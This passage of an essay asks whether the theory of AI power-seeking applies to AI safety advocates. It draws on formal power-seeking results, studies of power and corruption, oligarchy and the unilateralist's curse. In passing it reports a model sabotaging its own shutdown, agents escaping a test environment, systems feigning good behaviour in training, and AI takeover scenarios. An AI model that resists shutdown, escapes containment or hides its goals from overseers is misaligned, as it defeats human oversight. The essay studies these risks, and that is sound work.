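Turner and colleagues' results cover agents that choose perfectly in a finite world they can fully observe, which describes neither trained AI systems nor people. The paper states explicitly that the results do not prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense, and they concede that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking takes power away from others.

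Under the theory, the best action is sometimes the one that brings less power. In one of its example environments, one route keeps three end points open and has a power of 3/4, while another keeps only two open and has a power of 2/3. The second route is still the better choice two times in three, because it leads more directly to its two end points and the first would be a detour. Similarly, an advocate who wants Congress to pass one particular rule may do better to help draft it than to spend fifteen years becoming a senator.

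Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a more general version of the result, using decision trees instead of Markov processes and measuring power by the range of probabilities an agent can give to different outcomes. If one position offers everything another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose it. If that position improves the agent's options in every direction, as extra money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains "a non-trivial grain of truth".

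Real options are rarely so easy to rank, because most choices make some outcomes easier to reach and others harder. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof works for any number of outcomes from three up, but four make a clear example. One position gives the agent a veto, which lets it rule out any one outcome and face an equal chance of the other three. The other gives it a push, which lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that likes three outcomes equally and dreads the fourth is certain to get one it likes with the veto, but has only a 5/6 chance with the push. An agent that cares about just one outcome has a 1/2 chance of getting it with the push and a 1/3 chance with the veto. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on the agent's goals.

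What the theory implies about safety advocates depends on their goals, which vary. An advocate who only wants to prevent a catastrophe should want a veto over AI and little other power, while one who hopes to guide humanity to a particular future needs much more. A critic can't determine from the theory which kind of advocate to expect, though even a veto would be a great deal of power, because rich companies and several governments want the technology.

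Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is at least as good as any other position for an agent, whatever its goal. Tarsney shows that something close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. He therefore thinks the power-seeking thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining such power. It may predict relatively little in a world like the present human one, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for such control, and where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things they value, such as a quiet private life. Because safety advocates live in that world, their critics can draw little support from the mathematics for now. They could draw more if an advocate ever came close to controlling a superintelligent system.

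Tarsney adds that one person can gain power without taking it from another. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could have whatever toppings they liked. Each has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. People compete for power when they want different things and won't give way, which fairly describes AI policy since September 2026.

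### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad takes a more sceptical view in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026). He argues that writers on AI risk conflate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that many are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. The fear of AI takeover depends on the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks the usual arguments support only the weaker ones.

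Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Very few people want permanent control over humanity. Most lack the means, but he thinks most would also find the prospect unappealing.

Critics of safety advocates also tend to skip the step from pursuing some power to pursuing it to the point of catastrophe. The grants, fellowships and board seats are good evidence that advocates pursue power to some degree. A critic who says the danger is the same also needs evidence that advocates would go as far as catastrophe, and the grants and positions are poor evidence of that.

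Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. First, they mostly concern avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without disempowering anyone. Second, an agent that gains power in their sense is only better placed to get what it wants, which might be to help humanity or save the whales. Third, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer other agents to interact with.

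Another objection is to predicting an agent's behavior by counting its options. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave, where it only counts sheep. Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the environment, so the theorem implies that most goals should lead the agent there. If that is true, engineers have an easy fix for the problem. If it is false, because any intelligent agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, then counting options was never a good guide to what such an agent would do.

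Thorstad's remaining objection is that swapping values around does not describe how any real agent came to have its goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The theorem also covers an agent with those numbers reversed, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the number of criminal agents the theorem covers, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one.

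This last objection is stronger for advocates than for AI systems. People have long experience of how others acquire their values, and most of us can predict fairly well that a neighbour won't take up robbery. Nobody has comparable experience with superintelligent systems. Thorstad expects that such a system would have learned enough about morality to avoid the worst mistakes. Part of his evidence is that the language model GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster. But a model's answer is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the opportunity, especially when another OpenAI model, o3, has tried to sabotage its own shutdown.

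### The conditions for dangerous power-seeking

The theorems concern idealised agents. In an essay that followed his 2021 report, Carlsmith asks the more practical question of what must be true of a particular AI system before it would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways that are harmful and that its designers did not intend. He groups the conditions under agency, motivation and incentives. He says the idea of instrumental convergence is often too vague, including in some of his own earlier work, because a system can have some incentive to seek power without having enough incentive to do it.

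To meet the agency conditions, a system must make plans, act on them, and stick to them well enough to carry them out. Going rogue must also be among the options it considers. An individual advocate can do all this. So can an organisation such as Open Philanthropy, which chose its grants deliberately and followed them up for years. The movement as a whole fits the conditions poorly, because no one chooses a plan for all of it. It is also hard to see how it could be carrying out a plan coherently when the head of one safety group has tried to get the EA community to shut down. This makes Wang's allegation of a premeditated campaign more important, because a movement that coordinated in secret would be much closer to a single agent.

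Carlsmith's argument does not require a single agent, however. Several AI systems might work together because they share long-term goals or have struck a deal that suits them all. They might also go rogue independently, each for its own reasons, and still collectively disempower humanity. He thinks it matters a great deal how correlated their flaws are. Copies of one model will probably go wrong together, while systems that different companies trained in different ways may not. A movement that recruits people for their shared beliefs and trains them in the same programmes has some of this correlation. Its members could all make the same mistake without being told to, so the absence of a central plan is only a partial defence.

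The motivation conditions require that the agent care at least a little about outcomes in the world, and that it care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time to gain power and then use it. Safety advocates meet the first condition, and many of them judge actions mainly by their results. Longtermists meet the second better than almost anyone, since they are by definition concerned with the distant future.

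Urgency complicates this because some kinds of power take too long to acquire. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI system with ten minutes to finish a coding task, which may have no time to hack into extra computers even if they would help. Someone who expects superintelligence within three years likewise has no time to work her way up through a political party. She has reason to prefer power she can get quickly, such as money, a job at an AI company or a post advising someone who already holds office.

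According to Carlsmith, whether going rogue is worthwhile for an agent depends on how likely it thinks it is to succeed, how satisfied it is with its best legitimate option, how much it values the power it would gain (its ambition), how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get it (its inhibition), and how much it fears failing. He gives the example of an employee who could try to steal $10 million through her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and if she did, she would have to live abroad under another name. If she likes her job, hates lying and dreads prison, she won't steal the money, even though she would find it useful.

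An adviser in Congress might believe that a bill would reduce the risk from AI, and that she could improve its chances by misleading the member she works for. Working honestly is usually a decent option for her, because she has access to legislators and most of the public wants more regulation. She probably dislikes lying to her boss, and if she were caught she would lose her job and embarrass everyone who had supported her. On these assumptions, she would choose not to mislead the member.

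Her beliefs about AI could change the result. If she thinks that nearly everyone will die unless the bill passes, honest work that might fail looks much worse, and success looks much more valuable. An advocate most resembles the AI system in the theory when she believes the movement's warning this strongly. The more certain she is of catastrophe, the more her honesty depends on her scruples and her fear of being caught. Most people have both, but Bankman-Fried evidently had too little of either.

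Much of the classic writing on AI risk avoids these calculations by assuming a system so far ahead of everyone else that it could easily take over the world in many different ways. Carlsmith explains that this makes the argument much simpler, because such a system wouldn't risk failure and could choose another route if it disliked one. Its decision would depend only on whether it preferred controlling the world to not controlling it. No safety group is anywhere near this position. If one ever controlled an obedient superintelligence, its members would lose most of the outside reasons for restraint, and little but their own values would restrain them.

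Carlsmith doesn't think societies should rely on people's values alone, and they mostly don't. They teach children that crime is wrong, and they also make crime difficult. He doubts any human is fit to be trusted with unlimited power.

Critics who make the comparison usually miss the distinction in the employee example. An employee who asks for a promotion is seeking power, but she isn't going rogue. Carlsmith similarly says that an AI system built to run a company cannot be averse to all power-seeking, only to the unintended kinds. A movement has no designer, so the law and the rules of each institution have to settle which kinds are acceptable. By that standard, a fellowship that Congress allows is like asking for a promotion. To show that advocates were going rogue, a critic would need to find something closer to the payment system example, such as an adviser who secretly took instructions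 from a funder.

### Companies as agents

Companies have goals and seek power but have not destroyed the world, so these traits alone do not make an organisation a threat to humanity. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, makes this argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation" in the standard case for AI risk. Companies pursue goals that differ from humanity's, can do things far beyond any individual, and seek power, so the same reasoning implies that the future will be very bad. Instead, people and other organisations have more or less kept the problems companies cause under control.

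Grace accepts that companies may be different because they consist of people, who can rein them in, or because they are not intelligent or coherent enough to take over. But she argues that the case for AI risk then has to include this difference explicitly, so that it applies to AI systems and not to companies.

These reasons would also exempt a social movement from the theory. Its members have families, careers and consciences, and one of them may refuse to do something that would help the cause because she would go to prison for it. Recruiting more people lets a movement do more things at once, but doesn't make anyone think faster. Its factions also spend a lot of effort obstructing one another.

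Grace uses the term "pseudo-agent" for something that pushes towards a goal without taking every effective opportunity to achieve it. She points out that perfect maximising is computationally impossible, so every real agent, humans included, is a pseudo-agent to some extent. An AI system of this kind might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. It would plan and forecast, but it would never try to manipulate everyone's brains with nanotechnology, because such a person doesn't do that sort of thing. Safety organisations mostly behave like organisations trying to reduce a risk. They hold conferences, make grants and hire policy staff, much as a cancer charity does.

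She also thinks world domination is a ridiculous plan for achieving most goals. She would like some romance in her life, for example, and ruling the universe would probably help, but it is too difficult and expensive to be worth considering. Her argument applies less well to the advocates' goal. Stopping other people from building a dangerous machine means having some power over them. For an advocate who wants that, control over AI companies is close to the goal itself, and the mathematical argument about random goals is hardly needed to explain its appeal.

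*Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply on the EA Forum, objects that Grace chose the wrong organisations. It argues that governments are the most powerful organisations humans have built and that their record is worse than that of companies. Governments have built large stocks of nuclear weapons and apparently come close to using them many times, and some have seized great power and brought disaster on huge numbers of people. Companies might have behaved the same way if governments had not restrained them. Some company might well have wanted its own nuclear arsenal, but no government would let a large company keep one. The reply leaves open whether the record of governments strengthens or weakens the argument about AI.

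If companies are fairly safe because governments are stronger, then whether a movement counts as an agent matters less than whether something stronger can restrain it. Several powers can currently restrain the AI safety movement, including a president who could refuse the slowdown that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* wanted.

### The critics' dilemma

Critics who use the advocates' theory against them face a dilemma. If the theory covers safety advocates, the conduct that embarrasses them is also evidence for their warning. They had an unusual and often sincere goal, and they sought money, posts and board seats because these help with almost any goal, as Omohundro and Bostrom expected of capable agents in general. If the theory does not cover them, because people have scruples, rivals and bosses, critics cannot use it to show that a fellowship programme is the start of a takeover.

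The advocates' conduct is only weak evidence for the theory of AI power-seeking. People sought power long before anyone thought about AI, often because they enjoyed it or wanted status, and they would do so whether or not the theory is right about machines. Suppose we would be 95 per cent likely to see a movement like this one seek influence if the theory were true, and 90 per cent likely if it were false. Someone who started with even odds on the theory should then move only to about 51 per cent. Experiments on AI systems are much more informative, because human vanity cannot explain an AI system's behaviour.

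Critics also have ways out of the dilemma. One is to accept the theory for the sake of argument and ask why the people who believe it make an exception for themselves. That is a fair question, and it can show that the advocates are inconsistent, though it cannot show that they are dangerous. Another is to ignore the theory and argue from history, as Sankar does when he compares the advocates with Lenin's party. Andreessen can do this without contradiction because he never accepted the theory for machines. He lacks evidence about these particular people, but that problem is separate from the dilemma.

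Advocates who say they are an exception to the theory face a similar difficulty, because they have to name the feature that makes them one, and an AI system might have that feature too. If they say "we have good values", Thorstad's reply is that a well-trained system could have them as well. A safer answer is that other people can stop the advocates. People might also be able to stop an AI system for a while, but they could not stop a superintelligence with no serious rival, which is the case the advocates warn about. This answer protects the advocates only as long as others really can remove them.

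The warning about AI also needs less evidence than the charge against advocates. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about, and people take precautions against permanent disasters at much lower odds. But a 50 per cent chance would not justify accusing a particular congressional fellow of scheming. The theory can therefore justify close supervision of AI systems while proving very little about her. It can also justify refusing to give anyone near-absolute power, however well they have behaved so far.

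If the advocates turn out to be hypocrites, that does not make their warning false. A fire inspector who stores petrol in his kitchen is still right that petrol is a fire hazard, and his own kitchen is at risk too. Whether AI systems would seek power depends on how developers train them and what opportunities the systems have, not on the character of the people who first raised the alarm.

It isn't clear that the advocates are hypocrites. They would be if they condemned all power-seeking while seeking power themselves, but most of them condemn something narrower, namely AI systems taking power over humanity irreversibly and without its consent. Placing an adviser in a senator's office is a different kind of act. An advocate who tried to gain permanent control over everyone else's future would be doing what she condemns, and her theory would apply to her about as well as it applies to a machine.

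## Whether good aims make a difference

An AI system whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi would have no reason to keep people alive once it no longer needed them. Safety advocates want humanity to survive, and nearly all of them also want people to be free and reasonably happy. If one of them somehow gained control of the future, people would probably still have friendship, music and children, even if that future was bad in other ways.

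People fear AI takeover largely because an AI's goals might be alien. Advocates have human goals, which is a good reason to think they are much less dangerous than a machine when they seek power. Even if some advocates are vain, ambitious and often mistaken, the worst future they would choose might still be far better than one chosen by a system indifferent to human life.

### Human takeover and AI takeover

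Tom Davidson's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, written for the research group Forethought in January 2025, challenges this defence. Davidson asks whether it would be worse for a person or small group to take over the world using AI than for an AI system to do so, and he leans towards thinking it would.

Davidson first compares humans and AI systems on average. Evolution favored selfishness when our ancestors could get away with it, and ordinary life still often rewards it. Developers can watch an AI system during training far more closely than anyone can watch a child, and they work hard to reward it for being kind and honest. He thought AI systems at the time already met human moral standards better than most humans do.

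But neither the average person nor the average AI system would seize the world, so he has to compare the ones that would. An AI takeover would mean that part of the training had failed. Because nobody knows much about the values of future AI systems, those values could be very bad. This can reverse the comparison. Suppose, as an invented example, that higher scores mean better values and that each group's scores follow a bell curve. People average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If only those below −2 would seize power, the people who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

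Davidson drew a graph of this kind and then explained why he did not fully trust it. Whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on how willing it is to cooperate and obey the law, and only somewhat on what it wants the future to contain. An AI takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the system accept correction, but only moderate evidence that they had failed to give it decent values. A person who took over the world would probably be unusually self-obsessed, and might also be cruel or vengeful, which an AI system has little reason to be. He admitted, though, that a ruler with no rivals would have less need to mistreat anyone.

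Several readers on LessWrong, where Davidson also posted *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, thought he was too optimistic about training. One pointed out that a clever enough system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because that would keep it safe until it had a chance to take over. Another noted that AI systems often learn a different goal from the intended one. One system meant to identify tumours learned to identify rulers instead. Davidson warned that future systems would learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, which reward them for getting things done rather than for kindness. That warning has looked more important since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment.

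The most important disagreement was about extinction. One reader argued that almost no competent human wants humanity to die out, because most of what people want, beyond food and safety, comes from other people. Even a tyrant who wants everyone to cower needs them alive. Someone replied that a dictator with advanced AI could replace his subjects with more entertaining artificial companions, and that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed the help. The first reader answered that, unlike extinction, a brutal regime can end.

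That last point seems strong enough to save part of the original defence. Human goals make it more likely that a takeover would leave survivors, who might eventually recover their freedom. But Davidson's method exposes a mistake advocates can easily make when they appeal to their own good aims. The person to worry about is whichever member of the movement would agree to rule the world if someone offered it. That person may be nothing like the typical advocate, who may be kind and conscientious and would refuse.

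### Judgement that power distorts

Eliezer Yudkowsky warned people against trusting their own good intentions in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008). He suggests that a revolutionary may sincerely believe himself better than the corrupt rulers he wants to replace, then become corrupt without having planned to. Ancestors who behaved this way had more children, so people may have inherited both the righteous feeling and the selfish behaviour that follows it.

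If Yudkowsky is right, a person's feeling that everyone would benefit from her taking power is poor evidence that they would. He compares the human brain to corrupted hardware. A person can't rely on checking her own reasoning for errors, because she has to check it with the same faulty brain. He therefore recommends a fixed rule: "do not cheat to seize power even for the good of the tribe." He still justifies the rule by its results, since he thinks that people who make exceptions for themselves do more harm than people who don't.

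Most advocates could accept this rule without changing much, because it forbids cheating but not ambition. They could still apply for a congressional fellowship, for example, but couldn't defraud customers to fund good causes. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, several EA Forum posts linked to Yudkowsky's fourteen-year-old essay, including one that called fraud in the service of effective altruism unacceptable.

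Yudkowsky made an exception for a well-designed "Friendly AI". He argued that the tendency to become corrupt is a specific biological adaptation and would not appear by itself in an AI system's code. On this view, a good AI system could be trustworthy with power that its designers should never have. But those designers, with their corrupted hardware, would have to build the system and decide that it was good. Developers also now train AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, so the systems could learn human habits in a way that Yudkowsky's argument did not consider.

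His evolutionary story is a hypothesis. Psychologists have tested the simpler claim that power makes people behave worse.

### Experiments on power

In the first of two studies in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) randomly chose 162 leaders from 478 students at a Swiss business school. Each leader decided how to split points with their followers, who sat anonymously in the same room and had no say. The researchers later converted the points into cash.

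By default, a leader with one follower got 220 points and the follower got 190. The leader could give up 10 points to give the follower 20 more, or could gain 50 points by reducing the follower's points by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one. Some also had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and reduced the followers' total by 180.

Leaders with one follower and three options made a selfish choice about 39 per cent of the time. This rose to 61 per cent with more followers, 59 per cent with the fourth option, and 78 per cent with both. Giurge and colleagues found something similar with a comparable game in *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), where having more followers made leaders' moral reasoning less principled, while having more options enabled them to act selfishly.

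The numbers do not prove that power changed anyone's character. The total loss from the 50-point option stayed the same when there were three followers, so each of them lost only 20 points, and a leader may find it easier to take a little from three people than a lot from one. The fourth option was also more tempting, and perhaps the leaders were always this selfish and only needed the opportunity.

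Bendahan and colleagues partly addressed this in their second study, in which 168 students acted as leaders for fifteen rounds. Beforehand, the researchers asked the students what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3 per cent endorsed the selfish option. They then gave 72 randomly chosen leaders more followers after five rounds and an even more selfish option after ten. Among leaders who had rejected the selfish option at the start, 47 per cent of those with little power never chose it in the last ten rounds, compared with only 19 per cent of those with more power.

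Leaders who scored higher on a personality test for honesty tended to behave better at first, but they were no better protected against the effect of gaining power. This is evidence against the idea that a movement can stay safe simply by choosing honest people.

DeCelles and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), which combines a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment. They measured moral identity, which is how important being caring, fair and so on is to a person's sense of self. In the experiment, students wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, then each took up to ten points from a shared pool. Those who wrote about an ordinary day took roughly 6.5 points. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one took about 5.5. Feeling powerful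 seemed to make students with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of the decision.

Other research has reached similar conclusions. According to Rotterdam School of Management, Marius van Dijke and colleagues found that power makes less selfish people more helpful at work. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* describes experiments by Nicole Mead and colleagues in which power increased people's sense of entitlement, and the effects were worst in those who most wanted power.

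So an advocate who cares deeply about being good might use power better than most people. But DeCelles and colleagues studied how powerful people felt, whereas Bendahan and colleagues gave participants actual control over others, which is closer to running a foundation, and found that honesty did not help. Mead's result also matters here, because a movement that encourages its members to seek influence will attract some people who like the influence more than the cause.

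### How well the research has held up

These experiments should be read with caution because social psychology has a poor record of replication. In 2015 a large project repeated 100 published psychology studies. Only 36 per cent of the repeats produced a statistically significant result, and only 25 per cent of those in social psychology did (*An Average Power Primer*, 2026).

FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, an entry in a database of replications, records that researchers repeated a well-known study of power in 2016 and found no evidence of its reported effect. The original study, published by Adam Galinsky and colleagues in 2006, had reported that people who felt powerful were worse at seeing things from someone else's point of view. Bendahan and colleagues had cited this work to explain why power might corrupt.

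Larger reviews offer more support for the general idea. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) combines 813 samples, totaling almost 270,000 participants, and supports the theory that power makes people pay more attention to rewards and act with less inhibition. But a less inhibited person may also be quicker to help a stranger, so she won't necessarily behave worse. *Differentiating the Effects of Power and Status on Unethical Behavior* (2023) examines ethical behavior more directly, across 132 samples. It found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with higher status, meaning that others respected them more, behaved more ethically.

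*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) looked at experiments that temporarily made people feel powerful. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, it found no significant overall effect on helping, sharing or cooperating. But power made people considerably more generous when others could see what they did, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. When nobody could see, the estimate was negative, though too uncertain to rule out no effect.

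The split is based on only 23 of the results, so it could easily change with more research. If it is real, it suggests that powerful people often behave well to protect their reputations, and outsiders could not infer much about their private behavior from the generosity they show in public.

Power probably makes some people more selfish, though how much varies with the person and the situation, and nobody can yet predict reliably who will resist. In almost all of these experiments, the temptation is money or points for oneself. A dedicated advocate is more likely to be tempted to bend the rules for the cause while taking nothing for herself. The experiments don't show whether power makes that temptation harder to resist.

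### Organisations and their founders' aims

A movement's organisations could drift from their original purpose even if every member stayed sincere. The sociologist Robert Michels argued in *Political Parties* (1911) that this nearly always happens. He studied socialist parties, above all in Germany, because they believed in equality and so had strong reason to avoid rule by a few leaders.

Michels thought that a revolutionary party's size led it away from its aims. A party with hundreds of thousands of members cannot settle everything at meetings, so it hires full-time officials. They learn how to run the party, control its newspapers and money, and become hard to replace, while most members are happy to leave the work to them. Because the officials' livelihoods and standing depend on the party, they start to avoid anything that might endanger it, including the revolution it was supposed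 to bring about. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy.

Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested the law in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), using the editing records of 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. The existing administrators did more of the governing and more often undid changes that experienced contributors had made, though some of those changes may have deserved to be undone. Wikis had looked like a promising exception to the law because anyone can contribute, no one earns a salary, and administrators have very little to gain from holding on to office. If oligarchy develops even there, it would be surprising if a movement with well-paid jobs and large foundations were immune.

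But the iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied the International Typographical Union, an American printers' union in which two parties competed for office and sitting leaders regularly lost. Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together, so they formed clubs outside the leaders' control, where an opposition could organise. Defeat was also easier to accept because a leader could return to his trade without losing much money or respect.

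The safety movement has some of what kept the printers' union democratic. Many people on its forums criticise its leaders, as Ngo and Habryka do, and someone who loses an important post can usually find another good job. But the movement has nothing like the union's elections. If the leaders of a grant-making foundation start to care more about their access to AI companies than about the risks those companies create, nobody outside the foundation can vote them out. The printers' union was also unusual, which is why Lipset and his colleagues chose to study it. It shows that a group can escape oligarchy if it has the right institutions, but it doesn't support the idea that good intentions are enough.

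### Well-meaning mistakes

People who never lose their good aims can still do a lot of damage by being wrong. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) why this danger grows with the number of people who can act alone. They imagine scientists who accidentally create a form of HIV that spreads through the air. Most of the scientists think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon everyone knows.

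Suppose that five well-meaning people can each do something that would in fact be harmful, and that each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good and doing it. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one of them acts is about 41 per cent. With twenty such people, it rises to about 88 per cent.

Nobody in this example is selfish, and each person is right nine times in ten, but the group's behaviour depends on its most optimistic member. If at least three of the five had to agree before anyone acted, the chance of the harmful act would fall below 1 per cent.

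The founding of AI companies fits this pattern well. Most people who worried about AI did not try to build it themselves in the hope of making it safer, but the companies needed only a few founders who judged that their own company would do more good than harm. Ngo thinks this kind of judgement often led alignment researchers to speed up what they feared. Nobody has proved that founding those companies was a mistake, but if it was, the curse would lead us to expect someone to make it anyway.

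Real people's errors are seldom independent. If five people always made the same mistakes, the chance that someone acted would drop back to 10 per cent, but a vote among them would no longer reduce it any further. A movement whose members think alike is therefore at less risk from a lone optimist and at more risk from an error that everyone shares.

Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position give up some independence by discussing the decision with the others first, treating the others' restraint as evidence that they themselves may be wrong, or accepting the decision of the group or a suitable institution. Good aims help here because someone who cares only about the outcome, rather than the credit or the profit, has a reason to defer when deferring makes a good outcome more likely.

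But deference can also prevent beneficial acts. If any one of five people can veto such an act, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, the group will lose the benefit 41 per cent of the time. The first people to worry about AI takeover would have kept quiet if they had deferred to most experts of their day. It seems sensible to demand much more agreement for an act that others cannot undo than for a public warning, which they can examine and reject. An advocate who drafts a bill is in little danger from the unilateralist's curse, since the bill will have no effect unless a majority in Congress votes for it. The founder of an AI company, or the donor who pays for one, can act with far less agreement.

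### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object even if advocates gained great power, kept their good aims and made no serious mistakes. In *Republicanism* (1997), he revived an old idea of freedom, which he illustrates with a slave whose kind master never beats him or stops him from doing what he wants. On the common view that freedom means being left alone, the slave is free for as long as the master stays kind.

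Pettit thinks this is plainly wrong. The master can interfere whenever he likes, so the slave does as he pleases only by permission. He has reason to flatter the master, watch his moods and keep unwelcome opinions to himself. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone else's power to interfere at will, even if that person never uses it. The slave is still unfree under a kinder master, even though his life is better.

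This goes further than the worry that power will corrupt the advocates. A group that controlled a superintelligence and used it only to cure diseases and prevent wars would still dominate everyone else, because everyone's safety would depend on the group's continued goodwill. A superintelligence that ruled the same way on its own would dominate people too. Davidson asks whether a human or an AI ruler would treat people better, but if Pettit is right, either would wrong the people it ruled, however well it treated them.

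Critics of Pettit say his idea of domination covers too much. A strong man could overpower his smaller neighbour, and the people on any street could gang up on one household. If the mere ability to interfere is enough for domination, everyone dominates others and is dominated all the time. The philosopher Thomas Simpson made a version of this objection in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Pettit relies on citizens to control the government, but Simpson argues that citizens strong enough to do that could also crush any one person among them.

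Part of the objection has a good answer. The neighbours would first have to organise, and the law would probably punish them afterwards, whereas the master needs nobody's cooperation and has nothing to fear. Pettit also doesn't want to abolish power. He accepts that governments must be able to coerce people, and asks that those people share control over the coercion through elections, courts and the right to challenge decisions. But no such system is perfect, and a determined enough majority can ignore any court. Domination is more plausibly a matter of degree, which depends on how easily someone could interfere and how much they would suffer for it.

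Understood in that way, the idea is a weak objection to most of what safety advocates do. A congressional fellow has almost no power to interfere with anyone at will. A foundation has more, though the groups it funds can look for money elsewhere. The leaders of a company with the only superintelligence in the world would be far closer to the master's position, and people who objected to their decisions would have no one else to turn to.

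Some advocates might answer that they would prefer a kind master to extinction. That preference is reasonable, and Pettit's argument does not show that domination is worse than death. But a person who accepts a master in an emergency still has good reason to want a way to get rid of him afterwards, even if he is kind.

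## Whether transparency lets outsiders check the aims

Outsiders who want to trust advocates because of their good aims first have to work out which advocates have them. A sincere advocate and one who mainly wants money or importance would apply for the same fellowships, ask the same donors for grants and explain themselves in the same words, because these methods work for both. Outsiders can therefore learn little about advocates' aims by watching them.

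AI developers have the same problem with their systems. A system with bad goals would behave well during a test if it understood that its developers would retrain it for failing. Axios' *Scoop* quotes Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the alarm of September 2026, as saying that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". Developers can at least repeat a test thousands of times and change one detail at a time, which nobody can do with a candidate for a job in the Senate. The candidate may also be wrong about her own motives and so mislead people without lying.

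### Cheap and costly signals

Some behaviour helps outsiders tell sincere advocates from insincere ones, but how much it helps depends on how much the advocate gives up by doing it. Suppose an outsider is 80 per cent confident that an advocate is sincere. The advocate then publishes a list of her donors, which requires little sacrifice. Assume that 90 per cent of sincere advocates would do this, and so would 60 per cent of insincere ones. Out of 100 such advocates, 80 are sincere and 72 of them publish, while 20 are insincere and 12 of them publish. So 72 of the 84 who publish are sincere, and the outsider's confidence rises only to about 86 per cent.

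Suppose she gives up a large sum of money for her cause. Few people would, so assume 30 per cent of the sincere and 2 per cent of the insincere do. That makes 24 sincere people for every 0.4 insincere ones, and confidence that she is sincere rises to about 98 per cent. Giving up the money is better evidence because a sincere person is fifteen times as likely as an insincere one to do it, compared with one and a half times for the signal that requires little sacrifice.

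Seven signals that are easy to fake would be slightly better evidence of a group's aims than one that is hard to fake, if the seven were independent. They rarely are, because someone willing to fake a mission statement will usually fake a values page as well.

Donor disclosure is most informative when it is missing. In the example, eight sincere advocates and eight insincere ones do not publish their donors, so confidence that such an advocate is sincere falls from 80 per cent to 50. Not making the harder sacrifice lowers it only to 74 per cent, because most sincere advocates don't make it either. It is therefore reasonable to expect every organisation to disclose its funding, but disclosure is little reason to admire one.

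The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial estimate. A critic who starts at 20 per cent would reach only 27 per cent after the signal that requires little sacrifice and 79 per cent after the one that requires a large sacrifice. The critic and the advocate's friends could both reason correctly about the same sacrifice and still disagree.

All these figures are invented, and the real ones would change once people noticed that a signal worked. If a movement starts to reward sacrifice with attention and jobs, more insincere people will find it worth making. If 10 per cent of insincere people made the sacrifice, it would raise confidence to about 92 per cent instead of 98.

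### What Coxon gave up

Coxon's resignation is the clearest recent case of a costly signal. Anthropic's employees keep none of their equity if they leave before six months, and he told Axios that he left after four. He argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which answers the common suspicion that talk of doom is marketing. He still owns equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but public alarm about AI could easily lower its value, so he had a financial reason to keep quiet.

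This is strong evidence that Coxon was not after money. It is much weaker evidence about whether he wanted influence, because his post reached a vast audience and someone who wanted to be heard might give up some shares for that. Suppose that, of the 20 insincere advocates in the example, ten want money and ten want influence. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the first group would give up their equity, compared with 30 per cent of the second, the same share as among the sincere. After seeing an advocate make this sacrifice, the outsider should be about 88 per cent confident that the advocate is sincere. The chance that the advocate is after money falls from 10 per cent to less than 1, while the chance that he is after influence rises from 10 per cent to 11.

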